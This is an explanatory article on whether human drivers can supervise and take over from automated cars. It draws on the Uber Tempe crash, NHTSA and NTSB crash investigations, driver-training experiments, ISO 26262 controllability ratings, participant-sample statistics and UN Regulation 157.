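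The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had designed the software to suppress emergency braking briefly at that point so that the operator could take over, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The company had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. This left the operator to prevent the crash. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

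The operator was looking down towards her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator was well prepared compared with ordinary car owners. Uber accepted only applicants with no major traffic violations in the previous three years, and its training lasted at least three weeks. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. She had since completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, a total of more than 800 miles, and had received an award for her performance.

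The NTSB concluded that the driver's experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Earlier in the same trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

Uber's management made such lapses more likely. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to monitor the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, partly to run more cars. The second person had been able to spot hazards and had served as a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

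Uber had a rule against using phones, and a camera faced each operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Other operators may well have broken the rule without being caught.

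A single crash can't show how often test drivers lose concentration, but the 18 violations suggest that this operator was not an exception. Her case also shows that one assumption about an overseer can fail while others hold. She had the skill to take over, had trained for this hazard and would have had time to act, but she was not paying attention.

### Can training prepare ordinary drivers?

Most car owners get little more than a manual. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors, and none could name a specific new practical skill that automated cars would require. The interviewees generally thought existing skills would be enough.

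Shaw and colleagues then tested a routine called CHAT, short for check, assess and takeover. It works like the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" sequence that British learner drivers memorise. Before taking control, drivers check what is around them and assess what they will need to do.

The participants were experienced drivers who trained on their own for 15 minutes before driving in a simulator. One group read a document based on a Level 2 car's manual. The other watched a narrated presentation that explained the Level 3 driver's role and the CHAT routine. While the car drove itself, participants could use a phone or laptop, read, or do nothing. The University of Nottingham's *Driver training essential to meet demands of automated vehicles of the future* (2020) gives the main results.

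| After the car asked them to prepare to drive | Manual | CHAT training |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a tailgating car | 24% | 90% |
| Average time until first glance at the road | 21 s | 7.3 s |
| Average time spent still glancing back at the other activity | 11.2 s | 1.8 s |

These are large differences for 15 minutes of training. They come from a planned handover, so drivers would not necessarily take 21 seconds in an emergency. The test also closely matched the training, since CHAT tells people to check their surroundings and a tailgating car is visible in the mirrors. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that participants were probably motivated to do what they had just learned, and they say that a checklist cannot replace knowledge and practice.

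The manual result may be more useful. Three-quarters of the drivers who had just read a manual missed the car behind them, and many owners never read theirs.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of explanation and practice. They recruited 48 novice drivers in China, all of whom had held a licence for less than a year and had never used driver assistance systems. Each driver joined one of three groups of 16:

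- The baseline group learned only how to operate the system.
- The knowledge group also learned about its limits, past crashes and the driver's legal responsibility.
- The practice group received the same lessons, then rehearsed takeovers four times with feedback after each attempt.

Every participant then drove once in a simulator and took over four times, before either a construction zone or dense fog. They did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen until each request to take over, then had 6 or 10 seconds to respond.

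Both fuller courses cut the average takeover time by a little over 0.8 seconds compared with the baseline. Rehearsal did not reduce it further, but the practice group found the takeovers less demanding than the other two groups did and kept an average of 11 centimetres closer to the middle of the lane than the baseline group.

The trained drivers may have taken over faster partly because they were already less distracted. Before the request, the knowledge group spent 14.6 percentage points less of its time looking at the task screen than the baseline group, and the practice group spent 22.8 points less. The practice group also completed fewer tasks. The training had emphasised the driver's duty to supervise, and it seems to have made drivers behave somewhat more like the assessors. That is probably safer, but drivers give up some of the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to offer. It is also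 unclear how much faster a trained driver would be after becoming fully absorbed in something else.

### Training and complacency

Both training experiments tested people on the day they learned the material. Complacency develops later, after the system has worked well many times. The Tempe operator knew the rules and had practised the manoeuvres, so more of the same training might not have changed what she did.

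Laboratory research supports this concern. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It concluded that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it. Similarly, professionals in the prevalence experiments became as reluctant as novices to report rare targets. The NTSB also cites evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers and in aviation crashes.

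A likely reason is that training and experience teach different things. A course can tell drivers to keep checking, but on most trips a driver who doesn't check gets home just as safely. Months of such trips may influence drivers more than a lesson on the first day.

Training is still useful, because a driver who notices a request to take over has to know what to do next. After the crash, Uber added training modules on distraction and emergency manoeuvres, but it also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that track the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds an alert and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that the second operator and the live monitoring only began to address the problems with oversight.

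An employer can impose all of this on its staff, but reaching car owners is much harder. According to Wang and colleagues, guidelines that China's Ministry of Public Security issued in 2025 require carmakers to run training programmes for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. In Britain, some 40 million licence holders do not expect to take another driving test, according to the RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)*. Steve Gooding, the foundation's director, suggests that cars could coach their drivers through the infotainment system. Such coaching could continue for as long as someone owns the car, just as pilots have recurrent training throughout their careers. However, neither the Nottingham nor the Chinese experiment tested whether repeated lessons keep drivers attentive.

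## What happened when cars that hand back control were sold to the public?

Most owners of automated cars supervise them without such coaching. By the end of 2023, about two million Teslas in the United States had Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and years of crash reports document the results. Far less is known about customers with Level 3 cars, who are allowed to look away, and we can't assume the Level 2 record applies to them.

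### Level 2: Tesla Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

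| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the roadway | 145 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automated steering and the car left the roadway | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes, 13 of them fatal, are the most informative about supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in the 109 of these crashes where investigators could estimate it.

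| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds, nearly twice the average takeover time in the simulator experiments, but few used it. In 135 crashes where the car's data showed what the driver did, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. For steering, the figure was 78%. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway drove into the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

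NHTSA inferred from such cases that the drivers weren't sufficiently engaged in driving. That is probably true of most of them, but a driver who sees an obstacle and expects the car to brake would produce much the same data. Some participants in the Volvo test-track experiment crashed this way, while looking at the obstacle.

The figures also don't show how often drivers caught the system's errors. A driver who notices a lorry and brakes in time has no crash to report, so the investigation includes only cases where the driver failed to prevent one. Google's early test reports had the opposite problem because they listed only the errors that test drivers caught.

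The 111 accidental switch-offs involve a different weakness. If an Autopilot driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automated steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver had overridden the steering. Some of these drivers may have been trying to help with the steering. Other companies' Level 2 systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed by themselves, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched off. NHTSA thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

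All the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier in the industry because it checked drivers weakly and let them use the system very freely. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control.

Tesla recalled all the cars in December 2023 to make the warnings more effective and to reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the remedy by January 2026. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy works.

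### Level 2: Tesla Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions and turns, but it is still a Level 2 system. Its drivers therefore have more kinds of error to catch, and some of them leave very little time to react.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which cars using Full Self Driving (FSD) had reportedly broken traffic laws. Fourteen were crashes, which injured 23 people. Most of the other reports are complaints, which aren't proof that FSD was at fault. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two common patterns: driving through red lights and moving into lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

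At least some of the cars seem to have stopped at a red light and then driven off while it was still red. This error is hard to catch because the driver has just watched the car stop correctly and may have only a moment to react when it sets off. NHTSA is investigating whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If they didn't, even a trained evaluator might have failed, and it would be a mistake to blame complacency.

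The investigation was still at an early stage in 2026. NHTSA sent Tesla questions in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025) and in February 2026 gave the company more time to answer some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

A second investigation, which is further along, concerns nine incidents in which glare or something in the air, such as dust, may have impaired the cameras that FSD relies on. One of them, in November 2023, was fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have made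 a difference in only three of the nine incidents.

NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA will assess whether the system can alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

More deaths have followed. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further cases in federal records. Redactions hide important details of all of these cases from the public.

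A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, early reports said the driver had been using driver assistance. Investigators later found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Level 2: Ford BlueCruise

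Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they still have to watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks where they are looking. This makes BlueCruise crashes unusually informative, because investigators can check where the driver was looking instead of inferring inattention from a lack of braking.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes that together killed three people in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at more than 70 mph hit a stationary vehicle, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

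In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and between those glances he looked at the road for only one second in total. Over the last 30 seconds, his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 seconds. The car alerted him twice, the second time eight seconds before the crash.

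Even so, the monitoring system classed him as attentive for the final five seconds. It issued an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the count. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may also have believed it, since he did keep glancing up.

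The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but she was probably looking at her phone. When investigators had someone look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system classified this as looking at the road. People also crash ordinary cars when drunk and speeding, so this case is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio.

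The NTSB said both drivers were distracted partly because they relied too much on BlueCruise. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers set the system to speeds well above the limit.

Another feature of the design could have misled even a conscientious owner. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford explained that at high speed the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. This is a sensible concern, but the owner's manual didn't specifically mention the restriction. Because the car does brake for slower traffic, owners could easily expect it to brake for a stopped car too, whereas a Ford test driver would presumably have known about the restriction.

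The Mach-E's separate emergency braking system didn't help either, so the driver was the only remaining safeguard in both crashes. Ford said it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to reach a high enough confidence level to brake in such conditions.

### How does supervision change with experience?

Crash investigations select the worst moments of the worst trips. To see what drivers normally do, researchers record everyday journeys, sometimes for weeks.

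The NTSB summarises several studies of Level 2 cars. Drivers were more likely to do other things while using the automation than while driving manually, and they handled phones and built-in screens more. Both their average and their longest glances away from the road were longer.

The NTSB reports the direction of these effects but not their size. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn on the automation first, and people may prefer to use it on quiet roads where looking away feels safer. A difference between automated and manual driving doesn't show that supervision gets worse over time.

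A month after drivers started using adaptive cruise control, they were more than six times as likely to look at their phones, according to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The figure comes second-hand from an article by Raffi Krikorian, quoted in dshr's blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026). Adaptive cruise control only manages speed, so those drivers still had to steer. A Level 2 system leaves the driver less to do and could have a larger effect, though this study can't establish that. A sixfold increase also means little unless we know how often the drivers looked at their phones to begin with.

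The novice Level 2 users in the study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues changed in the same direction.

Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained people to intervene when a car made a mistake. When he owned a Tesla, he at first used FSD by default only on highways. Then he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough that he made it a habit. After three years, the car behaved strangely during a turn. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall.

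He writes that "we are asking humans to supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless". He admits that his memory of the crash is hazy, and he doesn't know what the system was doing. His account alone can't show that complacency was to blame, but few customers will know as much about handovers as he did.

### Are these cars safer than ordinary driving?

Drivers who supervise a car badly might still be safer than if they drove manually. People also get distracted when they drive manually, and a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance could prevent more crashes than complacency causes. Tesla says that FSD is far safer than human driving. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation doesn't rule this out, because NHTSA found a pattern of avoidable crashes but didn't calculate whether the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

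Tesla's statistics do not establish the claim either. In a letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that called the company's analysis weak and misleading. Such comparisons are difficult for several reasons.

The first is that drivers use automation on different roads. Suppose that people have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, with or without automation. If 30% of manual driving is on motorways, the average for manual driving is

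0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles.

If 95% of automated driving is on motorways, its average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 crashes per million miles.

In this invented example, the automation looks 2.7 times as safe even though it makes no difference. Weather, the age of the car and the age of the driver can distort real comparisons in the same way.

Companies also differ in which crashes they count. Tesla usually reports miles driven per crash in which an airbag or a similar device deployed. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report. Comparing Tesla's figure with one for all police-reported crashes would make Tesla look much safer than it is.

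Manufacturers never learn of some crashes. Tesla receives crash data from a car only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Many other companies rely mainly on customers to tell them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB got in touch. Because companies find out about crashes in different ways, NHTSA avoided ranking the companies by number of reports and looked at how individual crashes had happened.

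Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its driver together. A Level 2 system could have an excellent record because its drivers constantly correct it, and that record would get worse if they stopped.

### Level 3: few cars and narrow limits

In 2021, Honda leased the first Level 3 cars to customers in Japan, 100 Legend saloons with a system for motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, and BMW in 2024 with Personal Pilot. Both systems initially worked at up to 60 km/h. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on designated roads.

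The 60 km/h limit came from UN Regulation 157. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

A driver's failure to respond is much more dangerous at high speed. During a ten-second time budget, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres, less than half the distance it would cover at 130 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with equally hard braking the faster car needs about 4.7 times as far to stop. In a traffic jam, the vehicles behind are also moving slowly, so a car that stops in its lane is a nuisance rather than the serious hazard it would be on a fast motorway. This is the best argument that Level 3 is safe within its limits.

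The argument assumes that the car can detect when it has reached those limits. A hazard analysis that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite identified 87 ways such a system could act unsafely, with causes that included software faults, poor sensor readings and drivers who rely on it too much. Engineers worked out these possibilities on paper, and nobody has shown how often they occur.

The limits that make Level 3 safer also make it less useful. An owner can't read through a commute if the traffic speeds up or the road enters a tunnel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because demand is limited, the hardware is expensive and the systems work only in a narrow range of conditions. Mercedes-Benz, for example, left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. At least some of the pauses are meant to be temporary, and the companies plan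 either to bring Level 3 back or to move straight to Level 4. Ford plans to offer its first eyes-off system in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

Manufacturers gave mainly commercial reasons for these pauses, whereas Google decided against handovers after watching its own employees. The pauses therefore don't prove that customers couldn't handle takeovers, since a product that is expensive and rarely usable can fail even if every customer takes over perfectly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues do think that frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers engaged contributed to the pauses.

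Data on customers' takeovers are missing. The on-road research that Bazilinskyy and colleagues review consists mainly of experiments in which a hidden person drives the car, and of recordings from owners of Level 2 cars. It provides no figures on how quickly Level 3 owners respond to takeover requests in their own cars, how many don't respond at all, or how often the car has to stop by itself. A low number of crashes would also be impossible to interpret without knowing how much owners use the system.

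Participants in the experiments took over faster as they completed more rides, so an owner who uses the system every day might improve too. But owners who get few requests to take over would have little chance to practise, and one study found that drivers could be confused about which mode the car was in after leaving Level 3.

Level 2 crashes also can't settle how well Level 3 drivers take back control, because Level 2 drivers often get no warning before a crash. Level 3 drivers usually get a takeover request, and people who are poor at continuous monitoring could still respond well to a clear signal.

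Manufacturers could collect much of the missing evidence. For some BlueCruise cars, Ford already receives a record each time the system alerts the driver or the driver looks back at the road. Similar records from Level 3 cars could show how long each customer took to respond to a request to take over, and which requests nobody answered.

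## How do engineers and regulators test whether ordinary people can take over?

Early in development, carmakers have no records from customers, but they already need at least a rough idea of whether drivers can take over, because this affects how reliable the car's electronics must be.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who apply it list the ways a system could malfunction and rate each resulting hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is the ability to avoid harm through "the timely reactions of the persons involved", mainly the driver.

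| Class | Description | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

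A fault that could kill someone (severity 3) in an everyday driving situation (exposure 4) is rated D if few drivers could cope with it (controllability 3), but B if 99% could (controllability 1). The target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours of operation at level D and less than one per 10 million at level B. Engineers can therefore build less reliable electronics if they judge that nearly all drivers could cope with a fault.

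NHTSA's safety assessment of a generic lane-centring system shows how much a hazard's rating can depend on what analysts assume about the driver. One hazard, the system switching off without warning, got a B for a Level 2 driver who was engaged in driving. Because the analysts knew of reports that people misused such systems, they also rated it for a Level 2 driver who wasn't paying attention, and it got a D, the same as at Level 3. Another hazard, in which the system itself steers the car out of its lane, got a D even with an engaged driver.

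ISO 26262's controllability classes assume an average driver in suitable condition with standard training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) add in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the classes presuppose an attentive driver. A Level 3 owner reading a book, as the car allows, doesn't fit that description. The 2018 paper predicts that controllability ratings will rise to C3 for most hazards from Level 3 upwards, so engineers can no longer count on the driver to justify a lower safety level.

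ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a Ford using BlueCruise at 70 mph doesn't brake for a stationary car because Ford designed it that way, the standard doesn't apply. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. The driver faces the same problem in both cases, so engineers can use similar tests.

### The 20-participant rule

To classify a hazard, somebody has to estimate how many drivers would cope with it. ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary code from the European carmakers' association, lists three routes to a final proof of controllability. A company can convene a panel of experts from several disciplines, rely on a direct recommendation from the team that developed the system, or run a test with naive subjects, meaning people with no special knowledge of the system. Companies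 can therefore follow the code without testing ordinary people.

In a test with naive subjects, the company decides what counts as a failure, such as hitting an obstacle. It then puts 20 people through the hazardous situation, usually in a simulator or on a test track. The system passes only if all 20 succeed.

Forster, Naujoks and Keinath (2021), in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, explain where this number comes from. Suppose that a share c of all users can cope and that the company picks n of them at random. The chance that every one of them succeeds is

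P = cⁿ.

If only 85% of users could cope, the chance of 20 successes out of 20 would be 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of being fooled by luck, so a perfect score supports the claim that more than 85% can cope. For any other target c₀, the company needs enough participants to make c₀ⁿ no larger than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c₀).

The table shows the smallest sufficient sample sizes. Forster and colleagues calculated the rows up to 99%, and the last row uses the same method.

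| Claim: share of users who can cope | Participants needed if nobody fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| More than 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| More than 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| More than 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| More than 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Nineteen people are enough for 85%, so the usual 20 leaves a small margin. For high targets, the number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the company wants to rule out, so a claim ten times as strict takes about ten times as many people.

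Carmakers treat a test in which all 20 participants control the hazard as sufficient for class C2, even though that class is meant for hazards that at least 90% of people can control. Strictly, showing that at least 90% can do so requires 29 participants.

### What can a perfect score prove?

If all 20 people in a test succeed, the result is still compatible with up to 14% of users failing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often users face the problem. If a malfunction occurs once in 10 million hours of driving and 15% of drivers can't cope with it, an uncontrolled malfunction occurs about once in 67 million hours, which may be tolerable. But if 15% of drivers failed to respond safely to a daily request to take over, the system would be unusable without a very good fallback.

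The test often passes systems that give many drivers too little time to take over. In the earlier illustrative calculation, 2.1% of takeovers lasted longer than a seven-second time budget. If a late takeover counts as a failure, such a system would pass a 20-person test about 65% of the time. If all 20 participants were older drivers who had been reading, 8.3% of whom would be late, it would pass about 18% of the time.

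Good systems can also fail these tests. If 99% of users can cope, at least one of 20 participants will fail in 18% of tests. A company may then want to test a few more people, but Forster and colleagues warn against this. Suppose only 85% of users can cope and the company tests 19 people. The chance that all 19 succeed is 4.6%. If the company adds 11 more people whenever exactly one participant fails, and accepts 29 successes out of 30, its total chance of passing rises to 7.1%. The company therefore has to fix the sample size and the number of permitted failures in advance.

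Forster and colleagues suggest 59 participants as a practical sample size, because up to four can then fail without undermining an 85% claim. They consider studies with more than 100 people impossible in practice and recommend expert assessments for the higher targets. Companies are therefore least likely to have direct evidence from ordinary people when they make their strongest claims about those people.

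A pass mark can also look stricter than it is. NHTSA's driver distraction guidelines require 21 of 24 participants, or 87.5%, to meet the criteria for where they look. Forster and colleagues estimate that this result supports only the claim that about 70% of the population would meet them.

In *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) report that many guidelines for the interface between car and driver have no pass mark. They call choosing one an ethical matter, since any pass mark below 100% means accepting some remaining risk. A company can use statistics to work out how many people it has to test for a given pass mark, but the regulator still has to choose the pass mark.

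### Who has to be in the sample?

The formula works only if the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the product. Suppose that 99.9% of a carmaker's own testers can handle a takeover but only 80% of its customers can. A test with 299 of the testers would produce a perfect score 74% of the time, and the company would conclude that more than 99% of users can cope. A test with just 20 customers would produce a perfect score only about 1% of the time. Recruiting another thousand testers wouldn't help, because they wouldn't be representative of the customers either.

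Galaske, Farid and Bengler note in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that experts on controllability have often had advanced training in handling a car, which makes them more likely to pass the tests. They examine whether experts can contribute in another way, by judging how dangerous a situation is.

One study tested 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance on the same simulated failures. In one, the steering pulled to the right on a straight road. In another, the car requested a takeover because of an obstacle, and oncoming traffic left braking as the only way to avoid a crash. The participants rated each situation. The experts' ratings were higher on average, which suggests that they could help to catch bad designs early. But they disagreed among themselves about as much as the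 novices did, so a company can't use a smaller sample just because its participants are experts.

The novices were also unrepresentative of customers. They came from around BMW's development centre, their average age was 33, and only about 10% were women.

Academic studies of handovers often test young people from universities. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the Delft University of Technology community, and acknowledges that this limits how far the results apply. The 41 participants in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) came from a university and had an average age of 23. They had slept normally and avoided alcohol and vigorous exercise for the previous 24 hours.

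Samples like these can be good for comparing two warning designs, which was closer to the purpose of such research than approving a car. But a regulator can't use them to estimate what share of customers would cope.

The test conditions must also be representative. Before the experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the researchers explained the system's limits to the participants and gave them a ten-minute practice drive. Each participant then took over nine times. These conditions don't represent an owner who gets a first takeover request after a month. Repeated takeovers by the same person also aren't independent, so if 20 people take over nine times each, the researchers can't treat the results as 180 independent trials in the formula.

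Testing in real traffic would remove some of the artificiality. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues) describes a method BMW developed for doing this at an early stage. But even a realistic drive can't reveal complacency that develops over six months.

EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, addresses several of these problems in a newer code of practice for automated driving. It asks companies to use representative samples that account for age, gender, background and previous experience, and to consider whether a driver with impaired abilities, such as an elderly person, could control the car if the function failed. After launch, companies should look for fading skills, misuse and excessive trust, and their cars should collect anonymous statistics on misuse.

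This is much closer to what a test of end users requires. However, the code consists of yes-or-no questions for companies, and it still lets them approve a system based on tests with customers, expert assessments or both.

### UN Regulation 157

Where UN vehicle regulations apply, an authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for automated lane-keeping systems, the Level 3 systems that drive within a motorway lane. It is in force in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, and now also covers heavy vehicles.

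The regulation's term for a takeover request is a transition demand. If a limit is known in advance, such as the end of a permitted road, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point without the driver's help. If the problem is unexpected, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds.

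If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand, but it can start immediately if there is a severe fault. In the basic version, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, generally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

The faster the car is travelling, the earlier it has to request a takeover. At 60 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then stopping at that rate of braking takes about 200 metres. At 130 km/h, it takes about 525 metres. For planned handovers, the car's sensors and map therefore have to identify the limit at least that far ahead, assuming the car doesn't slow down while it waits.

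Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers, and the ten seconds in the regulation will be too short for some. But because the car must be able to stop by itself, a slow response to a planned request shouldn't cause a crash. That requirement is a stronger safeguard than a test showing that 85% of people respond in time.

The fallback is also risky, because stopping in a fast motorway lane endangers the traffic behind. This is presumably one reason for the lane-change condition in the 2022 amendment.

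The fallback also works best for drivers who do nothing. A driver who immediately grabs the wheel and swerves without checking the next lane ends the automation, so the minimum risk manoeuvre never starts. The regulation includes an attentiveness check for some ways of taking over, based on signs such as where the driver is looking. But a driver can glance at the road without understanding what the other vehicles are doing.

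Before any request, the car must check that the driver is available. The driver has to be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car also looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and within another 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep, the car could therefore keep driving itself for around 55 seconds before it starts to stop.

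This check can identify someone who is asleep or has left the seat, but not someone absorbed in a film, who still blinks and moves. The regulation effectively assumes that a driver who is awake and belted in can put the film aside and understand the traffic within about ten seconds. In the experiment on a Gothenburg ring road, attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic for some drivers.

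Regulators could also test the drivers themselves. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that an examiner should assess how well a candidate anticipates conflicts, manages the system and responds to a takeover request. Such a test would probably favour candidates who keep watching the traffic, even though the appeal of a Level 3 car is that they don't have to. It would also miss people who already have a licence.

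### Testing the car's own fallback

Shinde and colleagues propose a rating for cars that have no driver to rely on. It would measure "transferability", the car's ability to hand control from its main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state in time. A company would have to report how long the car took to detect the fault and start the manoeuvre, how long it took to reach a safe state, where it stopped and how often it succeeded. The rating would use the lower end of the estimated range for the success rate, to allow for the limited number of tests.

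Each rating would apply only to stated conditions. For example, a car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder may only be able to stop in its lane if another vehicle is blocking the shoulder. Shinde and colleagues want companies to report such gaps between the fallback they designed and the one the car can achieve.
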